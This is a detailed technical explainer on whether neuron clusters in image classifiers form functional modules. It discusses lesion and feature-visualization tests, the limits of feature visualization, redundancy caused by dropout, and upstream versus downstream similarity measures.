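If removing a subcluster lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on pictures of sevens, 2 points on zeros and something in between on the other digits, the range is 38. If it lowers accuracy by 20 points on every digit, the range is zero.

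The other measure uses feature visualization, which builds an image that excites chosen neurons as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neurons' activations. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases them, and repeats. Hod and colleagues ran 100 steps for each group of neurons. They then fed the finished image to the network and recorded the probability q that the network gave to each class. The entropy of this output is

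H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

With ten classes, the entropy is zero if the network puts all the probability on one class and 2.30 if it spreads the probability evenly. Low entropy counts as coherence because it means the network assigns the image that excites the cluster mostly to one class. This is therefore the only test in which an effect measure below 1 is favourable.

The table shows the lowest and highest values across the four ways of clustering each network. The chance level of the Fisher statistic is again 0.98. VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, had no lesion tests, and ResNet18 had no visualization tests.

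| Network | Class range, Fisher | Class range, effect | Output entropy, Fisher | Output entropy, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.91–1.03 | 0.646–0.701 | 0.92–1.23 | 0.931–1.105 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.70–0.94 | 0.527–0.635 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.970–1.026 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.97–2.12 | 0.407–0.695 | 0.97–1.12 | 0.930–1.124 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49–0.70 | 0.790–0.876 | 0.98–1.19 | 0.991–1.001 |
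| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 0.98–1.10 | 0.996–1.004 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.92–1.13 | 0.957–0.977 | not tested | not tested |

Only two of the 20 Fisher statistics for class range are significant, and all 20 effect measures are below 1. The pattern is clearest in VGG-16, where removing a cluster lowers overall accuracy more than removing random neurons does, but spreads the loss more evenly over the classes. This fits the idea that its clusters detect features shared by many classes. The output entropy results are close to chance. Four of the 20 Fisher statistics for output entropy are significant, but the highest is only 1.23, and on the ImageNet networks the effect measures are all within 1% of 1.

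### The odd result on CIFAR-10

Both significant results for class range come from the CIFAR-10 networks clustered by weights. When the team clustered the whole network at once, the Fisher statistic was 2.12, which is hard to reconcile with the effect measure of 0.407, the lowest in the main results.

A subcluster that beats all 19 controls must be above their mean, so it counts as at least 1 in the effect measure's average. If the effect measure is 0.407, at most about 41% of the subclusters can have beaten all their controls. If 41% did, they would add 1.50 to the Fisher statistic (0.407 × 3.69), and the other 59% would have to supply the remaining 0.62, an average of 1.04 each, which is slightly better than chance. But the class ranges of that 59% would also have to be close to zero relative to the mean of their controls.

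With eight clusters instead of 16, the Fisher statistic was 1.94 and the effect measure was 0.270. By the same arithmetic, about 73% of the subclusters would have to rank ahead of roughly 14 of their 19 controls while having almost no class range.

This could happen if most lesions in these networks change very few answers and a few random ones do a lot of damage. The mean of the controls would then be far above the typical control. Ties could also contribute, because if removing a subcluster changes nothing and neither does removing most of its controls, its rank depends on how the code handles ties. Either way, the 2.12 is weak evidence that these clusters specialize in particular classes.

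### Why a useful cluster could fail the class tests

A cluster can have a distinct function and still have a low class range. In the two-digit task, every answer depends equally on the left digit, so removing the group that reads the left digit would hurt all ten classes about equally. The class range would be close to zero, and the group would count as incoherent on this test even though it is a perfect module.

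A high class range can also mislead. Suppose a network is right on 98% of the pictures in every class, and a lesion damages it so badly that it answers "eight" to everything. Accuracy rises by 2 points on the eights and falls by 98 points on the other nine classes, so the range is 100, even though the damaged neurons may have had nothing to do with eights in particular.

The range also depends on only the two most extreme classes. ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes, and the standard validation set has 50 images of each, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. With so many classes, almost any lesion will produce some large rises and falls by chance. This makes a real difference between clusters and random groups hard to detect, and may partly explain why ResNet18's effect measures are so close to 1.

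Output entropy has a different weakness, because feature visualizations look very unlike the network's training images. Filan notes that researchers have built unrecognizable images that classifiers label with high confidence. A confident label for a strange image may therefore be weak evidence that the image contains anything typical of that class.

### The visualization score

To measure coherence with respect to features, Hod and colleagues used the strength of the excitation itself. The visualization score of a subcluster c is the highest value that one optimized image x reaches for

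|a₁(x)| + |a₂(x)| + … + |aₘ(x)|

where a₁ to aₘ are the activations of the m neurons in c before the ReLU. This sum is the L1 norm of the activations. For a convolutional channel, the team again uses the L1 norm of the channel's map. The optimization finds only an approximate maximum.

Neurons that detect related things can all be excited by the same image. For example, suppose two neurons can each reach an activation of 10 when a program optimizes an image for that neuron alone. If both detect the same kind of stroke, one image might bring both close to 10, and the score would be nearly 20. If one needs certain pixels to be bright and the other responds to an unrelated pattern in the same pixels, one image can't fully activate both, so the score will be lower.

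The table gives the Fisher statistic and then the effect measure for each combination.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.32 / 1.003 | 1.21 / 1.024 | 1.34 / 1.020 | 1.36 / 1.026 |
| CNN, MNIST | 1.10 / 0.998 | 1.02 / 1.004 | 1.09 / 0.933 | 1.05 / 0.925 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.871 | 1.00 / 1.013 | 2.34 / 1.327 | 2.67 / 1.379 |
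| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.043 | 1.90 / 1.076 | 1.82 / 1.066 | 1.85 / 1.056 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.061 | 2.23 / 1.099 | 1.87 / 1.046 | 2.01 / 1.081 |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The exceptions are all four results for the small CNN and one for the CIFAR-10 networks. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, true subclusters typically scored only about 9% to 22% higher than random groups, but the difference was consistent enough to give high Fisher statistics.

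In the CIFAR-10 networks, clusters based on activations did much better than clusters based on weights. Their effect measures of 1.327 and 1.379 correspond to scores about twice as high as those of random groups. The algorithm grouped these neurons because their activations rose and fell together, or in opposition, across real images. This makes it unsurprising that one image can move them all, especially as the score ignores the sign of each activation. The results for weight-based clusters are more informative because the algorithm formed them without using activations.

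Hod and colleagues conclude that subclusters "tended to perform coherent sub-tasks, but not in a class-specific way". The claim about coherent sub-tasks is stronger than the evidence supports. In one passage of his dissertation, Filan describes the result more narrowly, writing that it is easier to make neurons highly active together in clusters than in other groups.

### What a high score leaves open

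A high visualization score shows that one image can strongly affect all the neurons in a group, but not that those neurons share a feature a person would recognize.

Neurons that respond to different things can still get a high score together, because one image can contain several things. In the two-digit task, suppose neurons L1 and L2 detect different strokes in the left half of the image, R1 detects a stroke in the right half, and each can reach an activation of 10 alone. L1 and L2 compete for the same pixels, so one image might bring their total to only 14. L1 and R1 use different pixels, so one image can bring both to 10, for a score of 20. The score would then rate L1 and R1 as more coherent than L1 and L2, even though L1 and L2 are in the same module. The same problem could occur with convolutional channels, which respond to patterns anywhere in the image, since one image could have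 wheels in one corner and feathers in another.

Neurons that work together may also never be active at the same time. For example, a cluster that identifies the left digit could contain one neuron for each of the ten digits. Each image has only one left digit, so the cluster might get a low coherence score even though its neurons share one clear function.

The score ignores signs, so an activation of −10 counts as much as one of 10, even though the ReLU turns −10 into zero and leaves 10 unchanged. A group can therefore score highly on an image that switches off half of its neurons. These neurons may still be related to the same feature, as when one detects a bright edge and another its reverse, but calling the group "excited" is then imprecise.

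The score also depends on the scale of the activations, which can be arbitrary. If a neuron uses a ReLU, multiplying its bias and incoming weights by five and dividing its outgoing weights by five leaves the network's output the same for every picture, but the neuron then contributes five times as much to the score. Rescaling can also make a network look more clusterable without making it more modular, so when Filan trained networks to be more clusterable, he fixed the size of every hidden neuron's incoming weights after each training step. The visualization score has no such correction.

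Differences in activation scale could by themselves produce some of the high Fisher statistics, if a partition puts neurons with large activations in some groups and neurons with small activations in others. The effect measure might then still be below 1. The CIFAR-10 networks clustered as a whole by weights show this pattern, with a Fisher statistic of 1.46 and an effect measure of 0.871.

One remedy is to divide a group's score by the sum of the highest activations that its neurons can reach separately. This gives a share between 0 and 1, which rescaling a neuron would affect much less. Dividing each neuron's activation by its typical size on real images before optimizing would remove the effect entirely. But in the two-digit example the mixed pair would still get 1.0 and the left-hand pair 0.7, so correcting for scale doesn't solve the problem of images with several features. Near-copies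 of a single neuron would also get a high score after either correction, although their coherence would be trivial.

### A task with known parts

Nobody knows in advance which sub-tasks a network trained on photographs should have, so it is hard to say whether a cluster corresponds to one. In the two-digit task, however, the designer knows that the left and right digits are separate pieces of information, so a clustering method that works should put neurons that respond to different digits into different groups.

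Hod and colleagues built a version of this task, which they call halves-MNIST, by squeezing handwritten digits to half their width and placing them side by side in pairs. A 7 beside a 6, for example, has the label 3 (13 modulo 10). They trained MLPs on these pictures and clustered the networks in all four ways.

Instead of using optimization, they then pictured what each first-layer subcluster responds to with a method Chihiro Watanabe published in 2019. For each neuron, they calculated the rank correlation between its activation and the brightness of each pixel across the test images. Plotting each correlation at its pixel's position gives an image for the neuron, and the average of these images represents the subcluster. Neurons with opposite responses would cancel out in the average, so the program first passes through the whole group 20 times, flipping the sign of any neuron whose image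 points away from the others.

Almost all the resulting pictures show a response mainly to one half of the input. The team compared each subcluster with four random groups of the same size from the same layer, and the true subclusters were more selective in all four kinds of clustering. Random groups tend to mix neurons that respond to the left half with ones that respond to the right, so their average pictures cover both halves.

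This is the study's clearest sign that clusters can match parts of a task, but it is only an illustration. Hod and colleagues judged selectivity by eye, did not calculate a Fisher statistic, and say this isn't one of their key experiments.

The test is also partly circular, because the clustering already comes close to grouping neurons by their selectivity for one half of the image. For MLPs, the graphs include the input pixels as nodes, so weight-based clustering tends to group a first-layer neuron with the pixels it has strong weights to, which are often in one half. Activation-based clustering uses the squared rank correlations between neurons and pixels, and the pictures are built from rank correlations between the same neurons and pixels.

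The first layer is also the easiest place to find this split, because its neurons are connected directly to the pixels, while later layers have to combine the two digits. The team points out that a network could compute the sum perfectly with 100 hidden neurons, each detecting one of the 100 possible pairs of digits. That layer would have no clusters that respond to only the left or only the right digit, so a network doesn't necessarily divide its work according to the parts of its task.

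### How reliable feature visualizations are

The output entropy and the visualization score both depend on optimized images, and researchers have since found reasons to be cautious about what these images show. Some of the problems affect the measurements themselves, while others arise only when a person tries to name the cluster's function from an image.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested whether a network processes visualizations the way it processes photographs. The researchers used Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and made visualizations for neurons in its last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. For each earlier layer, they compared the activations caused by a visualization of a class, such as cats, with those caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is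 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

The test covers only images made for the last layer, while Hod and colleagues made images for clusters throughout the network. But the result suggests that an image can strongly activate a cluster by a route that real pictures seldom use.

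Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. In one method, they added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization and changes the network's behaviour accordingly. The visualizations of the last layer then showed patterns the researchers had chosen, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

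Another method is more relevant to the visualization score. Optimized images usually cause much larger activations than any photograph, so the researchers added units that are inactive for every photograph and respond only to activations larger than photographs cause. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing accuracy. The same change could presumably give any cluster a high score without affecting how the network handles real images. Nobody had altered the networks in the coherence tests, but the example shows that the score measures behaviour outside the range of activations that real images cause. A researcher could check this by comparing the largest summed activation that each cluster reaches on real test images with the largest that random groups reach.

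The problem also has a mathematical cause. A visualization approximates the input that maximizes a function, and the maximum is very little help in predicting the function's other values. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them cannot be sure of predicting its other activations better than by always guessing the midpoint. Guaranteeing better predictions requires strong extra assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line in a single input. The researchers recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm hypotheses. By that advice, a high score is a reason to study a cluster more closely, but not proof that its neurons share a function.

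Later work has made the manipulation harder to spot. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a way to change visualizations by further training, without adding suspicious parts, while preserving the network's internal representations. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both the synthetic images and the real photographs that most excite a neuron, so comparing the two would not necessarily reveal it. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) are instead trying to improve the images. In *VITAL*, they say that current methods often produce unrecognizable images full of repeated patterns, and they propose a method based on distribution matching.

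### Whether people can read the images

Even a faithful image helps name a function only if people can interpret it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excites one channel of Inception-V1, with a square covering a different part of each copy, and chose the copy that would excite the channel more. Some saw nine feature visualizations of the channel as a guide, others saw photographs that excite it, and a control group saw no guide.

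Participants got 60% right without a guide and 67% with feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. Photographs that produced strong activations helped about as much as the visualizations, with averages of 66% to 67% across the different versions. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given about 63%.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in a related test, in which participants see images that excite a unit strongly or weakly and then pick which of two new images will excite it. When the researchers replaced the strongly exciting images with nearly uninformative ones, participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison already allows for this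 kind of inflation because it included a group with no guide.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants clicked on the part of a new picture where they thought a feature would appear, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The features came from six vision transformers and were directions in a layer's activity instead of single neurons. The researchers analysed responses from 377 people. Participants saw photographs and heatmaps as well as a synthetic visualization, so the results don't isolate the effect of the visualization.

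People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of the model DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task. It scored 71, compared with 86 for a similar-sized model trained on labelled images, where 50 is chance. Someone who feels sure from a visualization that a cluster detects fur should therefore test that guess on new pictures before relying on it.

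## Redundancy: when a cluster is a set of near-copies

A trained network can contain several neurons that respond to the same pattern with similar strength and pass the result to the same neurons in the next layer. A clustering algorithm tends to group such near-copies, and the group would look important and coherent even though it only repeats the work of one neuron. This redundancy could instead explain the results in the last two sections, and Hod and colleagues discuss it in an appendix.

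### Eight neurons and two features

Suppose a layer's eight neurons are four exact copies of a horizontal-stroke detector and four exact copies of a vertical-stroke detector. The next layer works normally as long as one copy of each remains. The clustering algorithm finds the two groups of four.

Lesioning either cluster destroys a feature. Lesioning a random group of four does so only about 3% of the time, because only two of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight neurons, the clusters themselves, remove every copy of a detector. If losing a feature lowers accuracy by D points, lesioning a random group lowers it by D/35 on average, and the effect measure is 2D/(D + D/35), or about 1.94 out of a possible 2. In a larger layer of 64 neurons, with four copies of each of 16 detectors, a random group of four removes a whole feature about once in 40,000 draws, so lesioning a cluster would almost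 always lower accuracy more than lesioning any of its 19 controls.

The same clusters also score well on coherence. If each neuron can reach an activation of 10, an image of a horizontal stroke brings all four horizontal detectors to 10, for a visualization score of 40. A random group of four most often contains two detectors of each kind. If the two strokes need different values in the same pixels, one image might bring those four neurons to a total of only 28.

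Researchers who look for modules usually hope to find groups in which each neuron contributes something different. Hod and colleagues mention one that Nick Cammarata and his co-workers found by hand in 2020, which detects cars by using neurons for different car parts. One could still call stroke detection a sub-task, and the definition of local specialization allows that. But to someone who already understands one of the four horizontal detectors, the cluster reveals only that the layer has fewer distinct neurons than it seems to.

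Redundancy raises a cluster's importance when that cluster holds all the copies, but it can hide importance when the copies are spread across several clusters. Suppose the algorithm divides the same eight neurons into four clusters of two copies each. Removing any one cluster leaves copies in the others, so accuracy doesn't change and the cluster's importance is zero, even though its visualization score is still high.

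### Whether activations find more copies than weights

Hod's team has two replies to the objection that near-copies explain its results. One is that near-copies have almost perfectly correlated activations, so clustering by activations should be the best way to group them. If the objection were right, activation-based clusters should score higher than weight-based ones, and they don't reliably do so. The visualization scores seem at first to support this reply, since activation-based clusters had the higher effect measure in five of the ten comparisons and weight-based clusters in the other five.

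The reply depends on the assumption that weight-based clustering misses copies, which is only partly true. Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights have identical edges in the weight graph, so the algorithm will normally put them in the same cluster. If both methods found copies equally well, equal scores would not be evidence for or against copying.

There are two reasons to think the weight graph is worse at grouping copies. The graph ignores signs, so a neuron that computes x + y and one that computes x − y have the same incoming edges, although their sums are uncorrelated if x and y are independent and have equal variance. The graph can also miss real copies. If neurons a and a′ are copies, a later neuron that reads only a can behave exactly like one that reads only a′, but the two have no input neuron in common. So the reply is somewhat persuasive, but how persuasive depends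 on how many copies each method collects, which the scores don't measure.

The even split also has one large exception. In the CIFAR-10 networks, which the team trained with a dropout rate tuned for each layer, activations did far better than weights. The earlier version of the paper shows that this doesn't depend on the number of clusters. The table gives that version's effect measures for the visualization score.

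| Clusters | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.011 | 0.974 | 1.345 | 1.358 |
| 12 | 0.959 | 0.993 | 1.363 | 1.364 |
| 16 | 0.871 | 1.013 | 1.327 | 1.379 |

Copying would produce this pattern if weight-based clustering missed most of the copies. Removing an activation-based cluster did no more damage on average than removing random neurons, as one would expect if several clusters shared the copies of each feature. When the team clustered layer by layer, the effect measure for importance fell from 1.055 with 8 clusters to 0.994 with 12 and 0.956 with 16, which could also happen if the copies were split among more clusters. These CIFAR-10 results are consistent with redundancy but don't prove it, because removing smaller clusters may do less measurable damage anyway, and neurons with correlated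 activations will tend to share a high visualization score whether or not they are copies.

### Networks trained without dropout

The other reply is that networks trained without dropout and weight decay still pass the tests. The reasoning is that dropout encourages a network to copy features. If dropout switches off each neuron half the time, a feature that depends on one neuron disappears in half of the training steps, but a feature with four copies disappears in only one step in 16. Training without dropout removes this reason to make copies.

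The published numbers support only half of this reply. The lesion results for the unregularized CIFAR-10 networks also appear in the visualization table, where they probably belong. Other versions of the work don't resolve the problem, because the earlier version gives the accuracy of the unregularized networks but has cluster results only for regularized ones, and the appendix tables in Filan's dissertation also cover only the regularized networks.

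If the numbers do come from the visualization test, the reply still holds for coherence. Clustering the whole unregularized network by weights gives an effect measure of 1.033, more than four standard errors above 1, compared with 0.871 for the networks with dropout. The advantage is small, equivalent to a visualization score about 7% higher than that of random groups, but it doesn't depend on dropout. There is no usable number for importance, the test that the eight-neuron example passes most easily.

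A corrected lesion table would still leave some doubt, because the team removed dropout and weight decay together, and any difference between the two sets of networks could come from either change. The networks without dropout and weight decay were also more accurate, at 90.3% to 90.9%. Copies can form even without dropout, since several neurons may learn the same thing in a layer that has more neurons than the task needs.

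### What dropout does to the modularity score

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) give more direct evidence that dropout produces copies. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, clustered the neurons of each hidden layer by similarity of function, and scored the clustering with Q, a modularity measure from network science. Q is the share of all the similarity between neurons that falls inside clusters, minus the share expected by chance given each neuron's total similarity to the others.

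Dropout raised Q more than either of the two penalties on large weights that the researchers also tried. They had predicted that dropout would lower Q, because it should encourage the network to spread each function over many neurons. The increase was clearest when they measured similarity by how neurons respond to inputs, and it was larger in the first hidden layer than in the second. The number of clusters barely changed. It was rarely above six in a layer of 64 neurons, and it was mostly about the same in untrained networks.

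Q can increase because the layer splits into more clusters or because neurons become more similar within clusters than between them. Since the number of clusters was nearly constant, Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout made the neurons within each cluster more redundant, causing "subsets of units to behave like near-copies of each other". They add that the higher Q therefore has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

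Suppose that in the eight-neuron layer, neurons in the same cluster have a similarity of 0.5 and neurons in different clusters have a similarity of 0.2. Each neuron has three partners inside its cluster and four outside, so the share of similarity inside clusters is 1.5/2.3, or 0.65. Chance would give 0.5, so Q is 0.15. If the neurons in each cluster become exact copies, with a similarity of 1, the share rises to 3/3.8, or 0.79, and Q rises to 0.29, even though there are still two clusters and neither does anything new.

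Q can rise by the same amount without any copying. If the similarity inside clusters stays at 0.5 and the similarity between clusters falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the share is 1.5/1.9 and Q is again 0.29. Here the clusters have become more distinct, which is what a researcher looking for modules would want. Q and the number of clusters aren't enough to distinguish these two cases, so a conclusion about redundancy requires the similarities themselves or a test that interferes with the neurons. Copying is still the more likely explanation, because dropout clearly encourages copies and has no obvious way of separating the clusters.

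### Dropout and clusters in the weights

Dropout has a similar effect on the weight graph. Filan's team reported in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* that networks were "much more modular when trained with dropout". Filan's dissertation adds that CIFAR-10 networks were reliably more clusterable than 98% of their shuffled versions as long as they had both dropout and pruning. Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may explain the link between dropout and clusterable weights.

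If so, the link is indirect, because copying every neuron doesn't change the n-cut. In the four-neuron graph from the first section, replacing each neuron with two copies turns every edge into four. The weight that crosses between groups and the volume of each group grow by the same factor, so the n-cut is still 0.2. But a layer has a fixed number of neurons, so the more copies it holds, the fewer distinct neurons it has. A layer with few distinct patterns of connection is probably easier to divide cleanly than one with 256 different patterns that don't fit the same division.

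The usual control can't distinguish modules from sets of copies. Filan and colleagues compared each network with versions whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer, to check that the clusters don't come merely from the mix of large and small weights. Shuffling also gives different weights to neurons that were copies, so a redundant network may look much more clusterable than its shuffled versions. The random subclusters in the importance and coherence tests have the same limitation, since they mix copies of different features.

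### Telling copies from a shared sub-task

A researcher could remove only part of a cluster. In the eight-neuron example, removing any three of the four copies does no damage, and removing the fourth as well destroys the feature. In a group that combines different car parts, each removal should do some damage. But the example assumes that one copy is enough to keep the feature working. In a real network, a neuron in the next layer adds up its inputs, so removing three of four copies cuts the signal to a quarter, and accuracy may fall even though no information is lost.

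Replacing activations avoids this problem. The researcher picks one neuron in the cluster and uses a set of pictures to learn to predict the other members' activations from it. The researcher then replaces the real activations with these predictions on new pictures. If the network's accuracy stays the same, the members were interchangeable for the task. If it falls well below the intact network's accuracy, they were carrying different information.

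The test's result depends heavily on the choice of pictures. If most of the wheels in the pictures are on cars, a neuron that detects wheels and one that detects car windows may have highly correlated activations. Each could then replace the other, and the test would wrongly count them as copies. Pictures of bicycles would distinguish them, because the activation predicted for the window neuron from the wheel neuron would be high even though there are no windows. A good test set therefore needs pictures that show one feature without the others that usually occur with it.

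Another approach is to merge the copies before clustering. If one neuron's activation is always twice another's, the researcher can delete the first neuron and add twice its outgoing weights to the second's without changing the network's output. After merging, the eight-neuron layer has only two neurons. Each would form its own cluster, and Hod's team skips subclusters of one neuron, so all the evidence of specialization in that layer would disappear. The car group would still have several members, and the researcher could compare it with random groups drawn from the merged layer.

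Merging near-copies changes the output slightly, so the researcher has to decide how similar two neurons must be to count as copies. A strict threshold leaves some redundancy in the network, while a loose one may merge neurons that have related but different functions. Repeating the tests at several thresholds would show whether any clusters still beat their controls once the obvious copies are merged. Changing one kind of regularization at a time, as Lange and colleagues do, would also help, because a researcher could see whether the clusters that survive merging also survive when only the dropout rate changes.

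## Upstream and downstream similarity: two ways to group neurons by function

Two neurons that are exact copies have the same function in any sense, because they respond to the same inputs and feed the same neurons in the next layer. Most pairs of neurons are alike in at most one of these ways. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one neuron might detect a loop at the top of the image and another a straight stroke on the right. They respond to different things, but both might raise the score for "nine". Two other neurons might both detect the loop, with one raising the score for "nine" and the other for "eight". To group neurons by function, we have to decide which kind of similarity counts.

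Lange and colleagues' study, which found that dropout produces near-copies, was mainly about the choice between upstream and downstream similarity. They call two neurons similar upstream if they respond alike to the input, and similar downstream if changes in their activity have similar effects on the network's output or on its loss, the number that training tries to reduce. They compare two measures of each kind.

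### Four measures of similarity

Each measure assigns a non-negative number to a pair of neurons, i and j, in the same hidden layer. Below, hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and the sum over k covers K test images.

The covariance measure is upstream:

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (hᵢ(k) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(k) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Here hᵢ(k) is the neuron's activation on picture k and h̄ᵢ is its average activation. The result is large if the two neurons tend to be above their averages on the same pictures, or if one tends to be above its average when the other is below. Hod and colleagues built their activation graph from a closely related measure, so their activation-based clusters are upstream clusters.

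Input sensitivity is also upstream, but it depends on how each neuron would react if one pixel became slightly brighter:

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ)| / K

The derivative ∂hᵢ/∂xₚ, evaluated at picture k, is the change in neuron i's activation per unit of change in pixel p. Two neurons have a high similarity score if their activations are sensitive to the same pixels.

Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart, with the network's outputs yₘ in place of the pixels:

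Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ Σₘ (∂yₘ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₘ/∂hⱼ)| / K

Two neurons score highly if small changes in their activations push the same output scores.

The loss Hessian, also downstream, uses the loss L on each picture:

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

The second derivative measures how much a small change in neuron j alters neuron i's effect on the loss. Its use here follows the roboticist Lipson, who proposed in 2007 that a part of a system is less modular the more its effect on the whole depends on what other parts are doing. Researchers usually take the Hessian, the matrix of these second derivatives, over a network's weights, but Lange and colleagues take it over activations.

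In a ReLU network, the two downstream measures, output sensitivity and the Hessian, are closely related. The outputs are piecewise linear in the hidden activations, so the Hessian combines the same derivatives as output sensitivity, weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this curvature is almost zero when the network is nearly certain of its answer, so the Hessian mostly reflects the images the network is unsure about.

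All four formulas take the absolute value after summing over pictures, so opposite relationships can cancel. If two neurons push the outputs in the same direction on sevens and in opposite directions on ones, their output sensitivity may be close to zero even though they are closely related on every picture.

Each measure also has a normalized version, which makes eight in total:

Ŝᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ)

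If the denominator is too close to zero, a tiny constant replaces it. The result lies between 0 and 1, and for covariance it is the absolute value of the correlation. Lange and colleagues normalized the measures to prevent a few highly variable neurons from dominating a whole layer's score, but they kept the original versions because other researchers have argued that covariance is more meaningful than correlation.

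Normalizing also solves the problem of arbitrary activation scales, which affects the visualization score too. Rescaling a ReLU neuron without changing the network's output raises its upstream similarities and lowers its downstream ones, or the reverse, but doesn't change the normalized similarities.

### Finding the groups

To group the neurons, Lange and colleagues search for the partition with the highest modularity score Q. They discard each neuron's similarity to itself and divide the remaining similarities by their total. Then

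Q = sum over clusters of (w − d²)

For each cluster, w is the share of all similarity that lies between pairs of its own neurons. If each pair's similarity is split equally between its two neurons, d is the share that goes to the cluster's neurons. If similarity were spread at random in proportion to each neuron's total, w would be about d².

Putting every neuron in one cluster gives a score of 1 − 1 = 0, so splitting a layer raises the score only if the clusters contain more similarity than they would by chance. The search therefore determines the number of clusters, which researchers who use spectral clustering on the weight graph have to choose in advance.

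No fast method is known for finding the best partition exactly. The team's program starts with the whole layer and keeps splitting it in two, using an eigenvector, as long as each split raises Q. It then picks neurons at random and tries them in other clusters, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to avoid getting stuck. In the team's checks, combining the two steps gave scores at least as high as either alone.

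### A network with two correct groupings

A made-up network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs shows how the measures can disagree. Neurons h1 and h2 copy the input x1, and h3 and h4 copy the input x2. The outputs are y1 = h1 + h3 and y2 = h2 + h4. Suppose that the inputs are independent with a variance of 1, and that the loss is half the sum of the squared errors in the two outputs. The similarities are then:

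| Pair | Covariance | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity | Loss Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 and h4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 and h3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 and h4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 and h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upstream measures group h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, and the downstream measures group h1 with h3 and h2 with h4. Each grouping has a Q of 0.5 on its own measures. Scoring the upstream grouping on the downstream similarities gives a Q of −0.5, the lowest possible value, because none of the similarity is between neurons in the same cluster.

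Both groupings are correct. Grouping h1 with h2 shows where the network holds information about x1, and grouping h1 with h3 shows which neurons to change to alter y1 without affecting y2. The method in *Neural Sculpting* (2023) would produce the downstream grouping because it groups neurons in a layer that feed similar neurons in later layers. The early method of Watanabe and colleagues pools incoming and outgoing connections, so it would tie h1 equally to h2 and h3.

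Measures of the same kind can also disagree. If x1 and x2 are equal in every test example, all four neurons have identical activations, so covariance doesn't separate them into groups. Input sensitivity still separates h1 and h2 from h3 and h4, because it measures how each neuron would respond if only one input changed.

Something similar happens downstream if y1 and y2 are the scores for two classes and the loss is cross-entropy. The loss then depends only on y1 − y2, so the second derivative has the same size for every pair and differs only in sign. The Hessian measure ignores the sign, so it finds no groups, while output sensitivity still finds two.

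### What happened in trained networks

To see how often this happens in practice, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used 30 regularization settings, with nine runs each. Nine settings varied weight decay (an L2 penalty), seven varied an L1 penalty, which tends to push weights to exactly zero, and 14 varied the dropout rate between 5% and 70%. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, all at extreme settings, leaving 249. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks.

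The eight measures give eight partitions of each layer, or 28 pairs to compare. The team scored each pair with element-centric similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when knowing one partition makes it easy to predict the other. Upstream partitions were mostly similar to each other, as were downstream partitions, but upstream and downstream partitions of the same layer had little in common. Normalizing made little difference on average, so arbitrary differences in scale are unlikely to explain why upstream and downstream partitions differ.

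A low score could also arise by accident if a layer has many partitions with nearly the same Q. The journal version, published in June 2022, checks for this with a transfer test, which scores each partition on the other measure's similarities and averages the two values of Q. In the four-neuron example, this average is −0.5. The test broadly confirmed the pattern.

The journal version adds networks with two layers of 256 neurons and with five layers of 64, each with 15 settings and three runs. Upstream and downstream partitions differed in both. In the deeper networks, dropout raised Q most in early layers for upstream measures and in later layers for downstream ones, which also suggests that the two kinds of measure capture different things.

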